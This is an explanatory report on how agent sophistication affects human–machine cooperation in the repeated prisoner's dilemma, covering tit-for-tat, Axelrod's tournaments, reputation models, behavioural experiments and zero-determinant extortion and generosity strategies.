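# How agent sophistication affects cooperation between humans and machines

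## Repeated games and what makes an agent sophisticated

People now deal with the same software repeatedly, sometimes in situations where each side could gain by taking advantage of the other. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) mentions chatbots that already work as negotiating counterparts, financial advisers and customer-service agents. Researchers ask whether a machine needs more than a simple rule to sustain cooperation with a person. A program that answers cooperation with cooperation and harm with harm takes a line or two of code. A language model, an AI system trained on text that can converse and choose moves in a game described in words, is far larger, and it is not obvious that the added complexity leads to more cooperation.

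### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this research uses one game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs define it: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the "sucker's payoff" S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most researchers also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. The standing example here has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives a player these points:

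| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who follow this argument get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. They need to know only their own payoffs to follow it, and don't have to be clever or know anything about each other.

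Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash objected that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single round, and sketched most of the theory described below.

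### Why repetition makes cooperation possible

In a repeated game, a player can punish a defection in a later round. That threat fails if both players know which round is the last. They will defect in the last round because there is no later round in which to be punished. Punishment then can't deter defection in the second-to-last round either, since both will defect in the last round anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom play this way in long games until the final few rounds, but the argument is why theorists prefer games with an uncertain end. In these games, play continues after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so δ = 0.8 means five rounds on average.

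Suppose the partner plays grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good. A player who always cooperates with this partner earns R in every round, and the expected total is R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns T in the first round and P in every later one, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the choice looks the same in every round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

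R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used throughout this report, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Cooperation is worth more than defection at δ = 0.8 (15 points versus 9) but less at δ = 0.25 (4 points versus about 5.3).

Above the threshold, cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ, because a player who cooperates with someone who always defects earns zero each round. Both outcomes are possible in theory, as are many in between, so the result depends on what the players expect of each other.

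Let p be the probability a player assigns to its partner playing grim trigger, with always defect as the only alternative. At δ = 0.8, playing grim trigger earns 15 points against grim trigger and 4 against always defect, while always defecting earns 9 and 5. Grim trigger therefore has the higher expected payoff when 15p + 4(1 − p) exceeds 9p + 5(1 − p), or when p is above one in seven. At δ = 0.6, p must be above one half, and at δ = 0.5 the player must be certain that its partner is playing grim trigger. The payoff S doesn't affect the earlier threshold, but it matters here because a player who is unsure of its partner might lose points by cooperating alone.

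People's behaviour fits this picture better than it fits the threshold alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played one another. By the seventh repeated game, 14% of players opened with cooperation where δ was too low to support it, compared with 49% where δ was high enough. So about half still defected when cooperation was an equilibrium. Cooperation became common only where it was the better choice even for a player with serious doubts about the partner. Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their partner in the previous game had done so, even though their next partner was usually someone new.

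The earliest experiments with a random ending, which Roth and Murnighan published in 1978 and 1983, pitted people against a programmed opponent. In the 1978 experiment, cooperation in the first round rose from 19% at δ = 0.105 to only 36% at δ = 0.895. Each person played a single repeated game per condition, and the money went to the best performer as a prize, so the small rise is not evidence about machines in particular. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the later human data that, with the same payoffs and fifteen games of practice, cooperation would have risen from about 20% to 81%.

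### Five basic strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of the game. Five strategies recur throughout the literature. The table shows how each would play over seven rounds against a partner who defects (D) in rounds three and five and cooperates (C) in the others.

| Strategy | Rule | Moves against C C D C D C C | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | C C C C C C C | 15 |
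| Always defect | Defect whatever happens | D D D D D D D | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | C C C D C D C | 19 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for good | C C C D D D D | 22 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeat the last move if it paid well, otherwise switch | C C C D D C C | 18 |

Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. It scores 0 in round three, so it defects in round four. That scores 5, so it defects again in round five, scores only 1, and switches back to cooperation.

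Always defect scores highest in this table because the partner's moves are fixed in advance. The order changes when the partner responds to the player's moves. Over seven rounds against tit-for-tat, always defect earns 5 points once and 1 point six times, for a total of 11, while a second tit-for-tat player earns 21. Reciprocal rules work by changing what the partner does, so they need a partner that reacts to earlier moves.

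Because tit-for-tat forgives, it requires a more patient partner than grim trigger does. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, take one round of punishment and then return to cooperation. This yields 5 and then 0, whereas steady cooperation yields 3 in each round. With the second round weighted by δ, cooperation is at least as good only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least two thirds, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. A harsher threat can keep a less patient partner cooperating, but it also ends all later cooperation after a single lapse.

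Tit-for-tat became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. People also seem to use it. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the strategies in 15 of 17 experimental conditions, and that win-stay-lose-shift was never common.

### What "sophistication" can mean

All five rules are simple, and an agent can be more sophisticated than they are in several ways. Writers on human–machine cooperation often use one word for all of these ways, which makes their disagreements hard to follow.

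One way an agent can be more sophisticated is to have a longer memory. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains that a player's memory limits which strategies it can use, and that a player with no memory can only cooperate at some fixed rate. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) distinguish reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's previous move, from memory-one strategies, which respond to both players' previous moves. Tit-for-tat is reactive, while win-stay-lose-shift also depends on the player's own last move. Grim trigger needs only one round of memory if the player makes no mistakes, since it can cooperate if both players cooperated last time and otherwise defect. The number of possible strategies grows quickly with memory. One remembered round has four possible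 outcomes, which allows 2⁴ = 16 deterministic strategies, and two remembered rounds allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

Tit-for-tat reacts to its partner but never learns, so it responds to the thousandth defection exactly as it did to the first. An agent that learns changes its rule based on results, either before the game or during it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes neural networks that researchers trained against a library of some 230 strategies before entering them in tournaments. Such a program can learn a great deal in training and still follow a fixed rule by the time it plays a person. Only programs that keep adjusting during the game can adapt to their particular partner.

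A third ability is to infer why the partner acted, which psychologists call theory of mind. A defection after twenty rounds of cooperation might be a slip, a test, or the beginning of an attempt at exploitation. The best reply differs from case to case, but tit-for-tat always answers with a defection. Recognising a partner's rule is a weaker skill. A tournament program called Adaptive Pavlov played tit-for-tat for six rounds, used the replies to classify its opponent among the strategies its designer expected to meet, and then switched to the best response, all without inferring motives. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) applies the term "theory of mind" in this weaker sense, to players that optimise against their opponents' strategies.

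Agents may also be able to communicate. In these games messages are usually cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. They can still change expectations, the quantity p above. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) takes p = 0.5 as its benchmark for players who cannot talk. With the payoffs used above, that benchmark requires δ to be at least 0.6, and a message that made the player certain of a grim-trigger partner would lower the requirement to 0.5. A machine needs little intelligence to send such messages, since a tit-for-tat program could print a stock sentence announcing what it will do.

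Finally, general reasoning is the ability to work through a situation for which nobody wrote a specific rule. A language model that reads the instructions of an unfamiliar game and works out the δ threshold is reasoning in this sense. Reasoning does not necessarily favour cooperation. If the last round is known, the textbook argument leads a careful reasoner to defect from the start.

An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. A program with stock phrases can communicate without learning, and many learning algorithms cannot communicate at all. A complex agent can also play very simply. When Anwar and Georgalos had people play against a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tit-for-tat best described the chatbot's moves in every version of the experiment.

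People's beliefs about a machine can shape their play before it has made a move, and those beliefs may be wrong. A person may mistake a three-line script for a calculating opponent, or a capable model for a dumb one. Anwar and Georgalos cite a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues (2025) of 163 studies, which found that people prefer an AI to a human only when they think the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) varies beliefs and behaviour independently by combining three bot rules (always cooperate, tit-for-tat and never cooperate) with two labels, "AI" and "human". Under both labels, the most common pattern was for participants to expect cooperation and to cooperate themselves.

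A widely used classification treats sophistication as a single scale. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Nature Human Behaviour* also titled *Human-machine social systems*, classifies machines by their algorithmic sophistication, autonomy, generality, embodiment, sociality, number and variety. Expert systems with prewritten if-else rules are at the low end of the sophistication scale, and generative deep-learning models that keep learning from new data are at the high end. Tit-for-tat would be at the low end. The review also describes most machines active in social systems in 2024 as "relatively simple", including Wikipedia's editing bots, most of which match patterns in text or apply plain heuristics. The scale is useful for sorting machines, but it measures the algorithm and not whether a machine can talk or work out what its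 partner wants, so two systems at the same point on it could be very different partners.

### Two positions

On one view, a simple rule is enough for cooperation. The δ threshold depends on the payoffs, the chance of another round and the partner's rule, not on the partner's intelligence. A person needs a machine to respond reliably to their conduct, and a short rule is easy to discover and hard to misread. Mathematical results partly support this view. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, characterise "partner" strategies, which never defect first and make full cooperation the other player's best option. Even with limited memory, such strategies can sustain cooperation with an opponent who remembers more.

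On the other view, ability matters because a real partner has doubts, makes mistakes and may never discover the machine's rule. A machine that can learn, interpret a lapse or explain itself can reach cooperation in ways that a fixed rule cannot. Glynatsi and Knight found that longer-memory strategies can outperform memory-one strategies when there are several opponents. Supporters of this view disagree about which ability matters. Anwar and Georgalos cite Crandall and colleagues (2018), whose learning algorithm S# achieved roughly twice as much mutual cooperation with people once it could send pre-programmed messages, and suggest that the critical ability may be communication.

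## The case for simple reciprocal rules

The view that a simple rule is enough rests on three premises: people tend to answer cooperation with cooperation, a simple rule is easy to recognise, and cooperation is the best reply to a reciprocal rule once a player has recognised it, if the game is likely enough to continue. The view also depends on an unstated assumption that people who know their best reply will play it, and the experiments cast the most doubt on this assumption.

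### Axelrod's tournaments

Early support for simple rules came from the two computer tournaments that Axelrod (1984) describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. For the first, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, received fourteen, and added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two players who always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two who never did would score 200 each. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, which won with an average score of 504.

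The best predictor of a program's score was whether it ever defected first. The top eight never did, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds, and they averaged between 472 and 504 points. The best of the others averaged 401. Some of the lower-scoring programs were much more sophisticated than tit-for-tat. DOWNING, for example, estimated how often its partner cooperated after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, then chose whatever would earn the most in the long run if the estimates were right. But it started by assuming that its partner would not respond to its behaviour, so it defected in the first two rounds of every game, and many partners punished it.

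Axelrod published an analysis of these results and invited new entries. He received 62 programs from six countries, and games now had a small chance of ending after each round instead of a fixed length. Tit-for-tat was again the simplest entry, and it won again. Several entrants had tried to exploit forgiving programs. One program, TESTER, defected in the first round. If its partner retaliated, it switched to tit-for-tat; if not, it soon began defecting every other round. This worked well against tit-for-two-tats, a rule that defects only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second. TESTER came 46th, because its gains against lenient programs did not make up for its losses against the rest.

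Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to a combination of four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it forgives after a single retaliation, and it is clear. Clarity is the most relevant to machines. Axelrod argued that a rule benefits from being impossible to exploit only if other players know they might meet it, recognise it when they do, and see that they can't exploit it. His advice to players includes "Don't be too clever". Programs that made elaborate inferences about their partners were often wrong, and they treated a partner's behaviour as fixed when the partner was reacting to them. Other programs were so complicated that their moves looked random, which gave a partner no reason to cooperate.

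These results come from programs playing programs, and they support a narrower conclusion than people often draw. Tit-for-tat won, but short programs did no better on average than long ones in the second tournament. A version of DOWNING with more optimistic initial assumptions would have won the first tournament by a large margin, although revised versions finished in the bottom half of the second. Many entrants also knew tit-for-tat and designed their programs to cooperate with it. Axelrod stresses that no rule is best against every possible set of opponents. Simple rules also do much worse in many games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

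Some direct evidence shows that people respond to the rule. Axelrod cites two experiments from 1971 in which tit-for-tat drew a good deal of cooperation from human players, and researchers have since built it into physical robots. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports an experiment in which 41 West German adolescents each played three games of 100 rounds against a computer that copied their last move with a certain probability. The experimenters used two versions of the program, chosen so that a player trying to maximise points would treat them differently. Some players got a hint about what the computer might be doing, and others got none. Cooperation rates differed between the two versions in the direction expected of players maximising their points. People can evidently detect how reliably a machine reciprocates, whether or not they could state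 its rule.

### Cooperation as the best reply

Suppose a person has worked out that the machine plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat remembers only one move, so any trick that works against it once will work again whenever the same situation recurs. Axelrod used this fact to show that if neither constant defection nor alternating between defection and cooperation does better than steady cooperation, no other strategy does. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation earns 30 points, alternation 26.3 and constant defection 14.

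A clear rule helps only where the game already makes cooperation worthwhile. Below tit-for-tat's threshold of two thirds, a person who understood the machine perfectly would have more reason to defect.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about one of the players is enough to leave room for cooperation, even when the last round is known. Without that doubt, reasoning backwards from the last round seems to rule out cooperation. In their model, player A thinks there is a small probability q that player B can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise B is an ordinary player who wants as many points as possible.

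In a two-round game, an ordinary B defects in both rounds, and A always defects in the second. If A cooperates in the first round, it scores 3 + 5 = 8 points against tit-for-tat and 0 + 1 = 1 against an ordinary B. If A defects in the first round, it scores 6 and 2. If q is the probability that B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first is better when 8q + (1 − q) > 6q + 2(1 − q), or q > 1/3.

In longer games a much smaller q is enough, because an ordinary B has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. The proof rescales the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0, mutual cooperation 1, the temptation 2 and the sucker's payoff −0.5. Suppose n rounds remain and A has been cooperating. If B defects now, A learns that B is not a tit-for-tat player, and both defect from then on. B gets at most 2 points from this round and nothing afterwards.

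If B cooperates, A remains in doubt. A can secure an expected total of at least qn − 0.5 by cooperating until B defects and then defecting for good, since this earns n points against a real tit-for-tat player and loses at most 0.5 against an ordinary one. A player who copies A's moves can't fall far behind A, so B can count on nearly as much by playing tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues work out a minimum for what B gets by cooperating now, which comes to q(n − 2) − 4 at these payoffs. That is more than 2 whenever

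n > 2 + 6/q.

An ordinary B plays exactly like tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain if q = 0.1, or more than 602 if q = 0.01. The upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so in a very long game the players cooperate in almost every round. The limits are also loose. If A were certain that B played tit-for-tat, the formula would guarantee cooperation only until eight rounds remained, but A's best plan would be to defect only in the last round.

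The model gives a reason to care about rules more than motives. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who suspect that their partner might simply enjoy mutual cooperation. If only one player suspects this, both still defect throughout, and if both suspect it, they may or may not cooperate. A small chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat supports cooperation more strongly, because it gives even an ordinary partner a reputation worth protecting. In that case, a calculating player does best by behaving like a simple program.

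Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model by changing what people believed about their opponents. Participants played 20 separate ten-round games. In some conditions, they knew the probability that their opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat rather than another participant. Cooperation rose with that probability, as Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) note in *Facing the Grim Truth*. Another group changed partners constantly, so nobody in it could build a reputation.

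Andreoni and Miller concluded that the results strongly supported the reputation model, but reputation did not explain all of the cooperation. Players in the group with changing partners kept cooperating at a steady rate through 200 single rounds, although a reputation could not help them in later rounds. Andreoni and Miller took this as a sign that a significant number of people are altruistic, and they called the tendency to cooperate that people bring with them to the laboratory "homemade altruism". The results therefore support the first step of the argument for simple rules, which is that many people start out willing to cooperate and become more willing when they believe their partner may reciprocate mechanically. The experiment is less informative about machines themselves, because a player who might be facing the computer could also have been facing a person.

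Later evidence also counts against strict backward reasoning. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined a meta-analysis with a new experiment and found that the game's payoffs and length significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start. If everyone reasoned backwards from the last round, neither would make a difference.

### When people know the machine's rule

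The most direct test of the argument is to tell people the rule and see what they do. Duffy and colleagues had people play against a robot (a computer program) that used grim trigger. They explained the rule and required everyone to pass a quiz on it before starting. The screen showed the robot's next move in every round. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15 points, the threshold for δ was again 0.5, so the best plan was to cooperate throughout when δ was higher and to defect throughout when it was lower. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ.

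Students playing online and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk faced values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7. A later group of students played in a laboratory with values from 0.1 to 0.85. The last column gives players' share of possible earnings, where 0% is the lowest possible score and 100% is the score from the best plan.

| Players | Cooperated in round one at δ = 0.1 | Cooperated in round one at the highest δ | Cooperated after defecting, at least once | Share of possible earnings |
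|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 students, online | 9.5% | 76% | 52% | 83.5% |
| 149 online workers | 25.5% | 74% | 54% | 78.3% |
| 101 students, laboratory | 15.4% | 78% | about 60% | 70.5% |

About three quarters of players opened with cooperation when it was clearly to their advantage, which is good evidence for the value of a known rule. Duffy and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments in which people played each other that first-round cooperation would be about 63% at δ = 0.7, even after 25 games of practice. The comparison is with a prediction, not a control group, but it suggests that doubt about the partner's strategy reduces cooperation between people by a fair amount.

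The remaining quarter is harder to explain. At δ = 0.85, cooperating throughout had an expected value of 500 points and defecting immediately had one of 290, yet more than a fifth of players defected in the first round. Players also didn't always cooperate because it earned them more points, since roughly half of each group cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.4, where defection was the better plan. Only six of the 350 participants made the best choice in every round of every game.

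Many players also abandoned cooperation partway through a game. In what Duffy and colleagues call "end-timing", a player cooperates for a while, guesses that the next round will be the last, and defects in the hope of collecting 120 points without being punished. Only 22% to 31% of each group never switched from cooperation to defection within a game. The guess has no basis, because the chance of another round stays the same however long the game has lasted. End-timing reduced earnings in the laboratory group, whose games were longer. About 86% of the players in that group would have earned more by cooperating in every round of every game, including those where defection was the better plan.

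The other common failure was to return to cooperation after defecting. Against grim trigger this is always a mistake, since the robot never cooperates again. Players who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning made this mistake less often, and it became rarer with practice but never disappeared. Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger partly because it made such errors easy to identify. Against tit-for-tat, however, a player who returns to cooperation gets the robot to cooperate again, so the same people might well have cooperated more with a forgiving strategy.

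The argument for simple rules therefore has to separate the best reply from what people do. Cooperating is the best reply, but even when people know the rule, some don't cooperate and many do so inconsistently, though most do cooperate. Greater clarity could hardly have helped these players, who already knew the robot's whole strategy. A more sophisticated machine would have needed some other way to do better with them, such as talking a player out of a bad gamble.

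### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat has a weakness of its own when players make mistakes. One of Axelrod's examples is a game between tit-for-tat and JOSS, a program that plays tit-for-tat but defects 10% of the time after its partner has cooperated. JOSS first defected unprovoked in round six. Tit-for-tat retaliated, JOSS retaliated in turn, and the two kept taking turns defecting. After JOSS defected unprovoked again in round 25, both programs defected in every remaining round. They finished with 236 and 241 points out of a possible 600 or so.

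When two players both use tit-for-tat, an accidental defection has the same effect as a deliberate one. Suppose they start by cooperating, and each has a small chance of making the opposite move to the one the rule prescribes. After one error, they take turns defecting. The next error is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to leave both players defecting. If both are defecting, another error returns them to taking turns.

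The long-run result follows from how often these changes happen. Either player's error can end mutual cooperation, so the pair leaves it with probability 2e per round (ignoring the very rare rounds in which both players err). Only one of the two possible errors leads from alternation back to mutual cooperation, so that change has probability e. For the two flows to balance, the players must spend twice as much time alternating as they spend in mutual cooperation. The same reasoning applies to mutual defection. They therefore spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player cooperates half the time, and the average payoff per round is

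¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

If two tit-for-tat players sometimes make errors, in the long run they cooperate only half the time and do no better than if they tossed coins. Making errors rarer only delays the decline. If each move has a probability e of error, the probability that a player cooperates in round t is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ᵗ. With an error rate of 1%, it falls to about 75% by round 34 and 57% by round 100. Grim trigger does even worse, because a single error by either player ends cooperation for good.

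### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat ends cycles of retaliation by forgiving some defections. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability g. A higher g ends these cycles sooner, but if g is too high, defection becomes profitable.

The payoffs limit how generous a player can be. A partner who defects once gains 2 points, earning 5 instead of 3. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and a partner who has returned to cooperation then loses 3 points. In a long game, a single defection therefore gains the partner nothing as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A partner who defected in every round would average 1 + 4g points, which is less than the 3 from cooperating as long as g is below 1/2, so 1/3 is the stricter limit.

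Random forgiveness avoids a weakness of tit-for-two-tats, which a partner can exploit by defecting every other round. Against tit-for-two-tats, that partner earns 5 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 4. Against generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3, the same partner earns 5 in one round and an average of 1 in the next. This averages 3 per round, the same as the partner would earn by always cooperating.

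Two generous players recover quickly from mistakes. After an error, the injured player forgives it one time in three. If that player retaliates, the other has the same chance of forgiving the retaliation, so one error leads to two retaliations on average instead of an open-ended series. With an error rate of 1% and g = 1/3, each player cooperates in about 97% of rounds and earns an average of 2.97 points, compared with 2.25 for ordinary tit-for-tat.

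Players can forgive less often in games that may end soon, because the punishment may never come. The condition then becomes 3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2. A player can forgive about 26% of defections at δ = 0.9 and about 17% at δ = 0.8. At δ = 2/3 a player can forgive none, so the strategy becomes ordinary tit-for-tat.

These figures describe two programs that both retaliate. A person who defects by mistake against a tit-for-tat machine can restore cooperation by accepting one retaliation and continuing to cooperate, so the machine's generosity matters most with people who retaliate in turn. Generosity also makes the machine's strategy somewhat less clear, and Axelrod valued clarity. A person who defects against generous tit-for-tat and goes unpunished may conclude that the machine is easy to exploit, and will need several more rounds to learn otherwise.

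## Short memory, extortion and generosity

Tit-for-tat and its generous variant depend only on the previous round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a partner who remembers the whole game gains no advantage from the extra memory against a fixed short-memory strategy. They also showed that a player with one round of memory can enforce an unequal split of the gains from cooperation.

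### What the memory theorem proves

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The outcomes are usually listed in this order: both cooperated, only the player cooperated, only the partner cooperated, neither cooperated. In this notation, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay-lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1).

Suppose X plays a memory-one strategy and Y consults the last thousand rounds. Y's response to a round of mutual cooperation then depends on what happened earlier. Perhaps Y always cooperates in some stretches of the game and seldom does in others, averaging 70%. X sees only the last round and can't react to the difference. If Y simply cooperated with probability 0.7 after every round of mutual cooperation, and likewise used its average cooperation rate after each of the other three outcomes, each outcome would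 occur as often as before and neither player's score would change. So for every long-memory strategy, some memory-one strategy does exactly as well against X. The argument works for any length of memory, so Y never needs to remember more than X does.

The proof assumes that the players repeat the same game indefinitely, with the same moves and payoffs, and that X's strategy is fixed and depends only on recent rounds that both players remember. It also assumes that the players choose their moves independently in each round, given what they remember, and that scores are averaged over the whole game.

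The theorem doesn't give Y a way to find the equivalent short strategy. Press and Dyson note that Y would have to play or simulate the long strategy for some time to calculate the averages. A person facing an unfamiliar machine may likewise need a good memory to learn how it behaves, even if the best reply is simple.

The theorem also applies only to a single opponent. Glynatsi and Knight found the advantage of longer memory against several opponents by testing strategies on 152 random pairs of memory-one players. An optimised strategy that also used each opponent's first two moves never did worse than the best memory-one strategy and often did better, presumably because those moves gave some indication of which opponent it faced.

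### How one player can tie two scores together

Press and Dyson's other result concerns the scores themselves. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes, in the order given above, and let p₁ to p₄ be X's probabilities of cooperating after them. X cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Calculated from the previous round's outcome, the same share is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. Over a long game the two must agree, so

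(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

This equation holds whatever Y does. Y's behaviour affects the shares v, but X chooses the four numbers that multiply them. If X makes each number a fixed combination of the two players' payoffs in that outcome, the equation becomes a linear relation between their average scores. Press and Dyson call such a strategy zero-determinant, because in their own derivation the relation appears when a determinant equals zero.

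With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy is (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which fixes the partner's average at 2 points. A partner who always cooperates gets 3 points in two thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, while one who always defects gets 5 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest, so both average 2. X can fix the partner's score anywhere between 1 and 3 in this way, but can't fix its own.

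Y can't escape even by changing strategy from one move to the next. Ueda (2026) notes in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* that Akin later extended the result to partners whose strategies aren't restricted to a limited number of past rounds.

### Extortion with a factor of 3

An extortionate strategy ties the scores together in X's favour. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so anything above 1 is a gain from cooperation. If x and y are the players' average scores, an extortion factor of 3 means that

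x − 1 = 3(y − 1).

To enforce this, X calculates (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1) for each outcome and multiplies the result by a constant. Any positive constant up to 1/13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson use the midpoint, 1/26.

| Previous round | Calculation | Multiplied by 1/26 | X cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | −4/26 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
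| Only X cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | −13/26 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Y gives in and always cooperates. X then stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and resumes with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. Y averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 points, which is the most it can get against X. X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 points it would get from constant mutual cooperation. If Y always defects, X eventually defects permanently too, and both average 1 point.

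Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with an extortion factor of 1, which makes the two scores equal. A higher factor favors the extortioner more but gives the partner less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows without limit, the extortioner's best possible score approaches 4⅓ and the partner's falls toward 1.

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of partner. One adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering what X might be thinking. In their numerical trials with a factor of 5, such partners made small improvements until X had the highest score the scheme allows, 3.94 points to the partner's 1.59. The other kind has a theory of mind and realises that X might change strategy in response to a refusal. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both worse off. With a factor of 3, X loses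 three points for every point the partner gives up by refusing, so refusal is a serious threat.

Refusal makes sense for Y only if X might give way. X will not give way if it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, and an ordinary computer program is in that position. *Outlearning extortioners* takes the partner's side of the problem and argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

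### How people responded to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 volunteers from a first-year biology course in Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The instructions didn't give the number of rounds or reveal whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Volunteers sat in groups of six, separated by partitions, so many may have assumed they were playing one another.

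Two programs were extortionate and two were generous. In a generous zero-determinant strategy, the baseline for scores is the 3 points each player gets for mutual cooperation, rather than the 1 point each gets for mutual defection. The strongly generous program enforced 3 − x = 3(3 − y), where x was its own score and y was the person's, so it fell three times as far short of 3 points as the person did. The mild programs used a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. Each point was worth 10 euro cents.

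| Program | People | Probabilities of cooperating | Program's earnings per round if the person always cooperated | Actual earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

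The extortionate programs outscored the people they played, as the theory requires, but they earned less than the generous programs did. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. Their cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. The change against the extortionate programs, from 30.3% to 39.7%, was not significant, and a third of those players didn't cooperate at all in the last ten rounds.

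Money doesn't explain the difference, because a person who switched from constant defection to constant cooperation would have gained more against the strong extortioner (0.91 points per round) than against the strongly generous program (0.77). Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals to cooperate as costly punishment. When people cooperated 10 percentage points less with the strong extortioner, they lost about 1.1 cents per round and the program lost about 2.9. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

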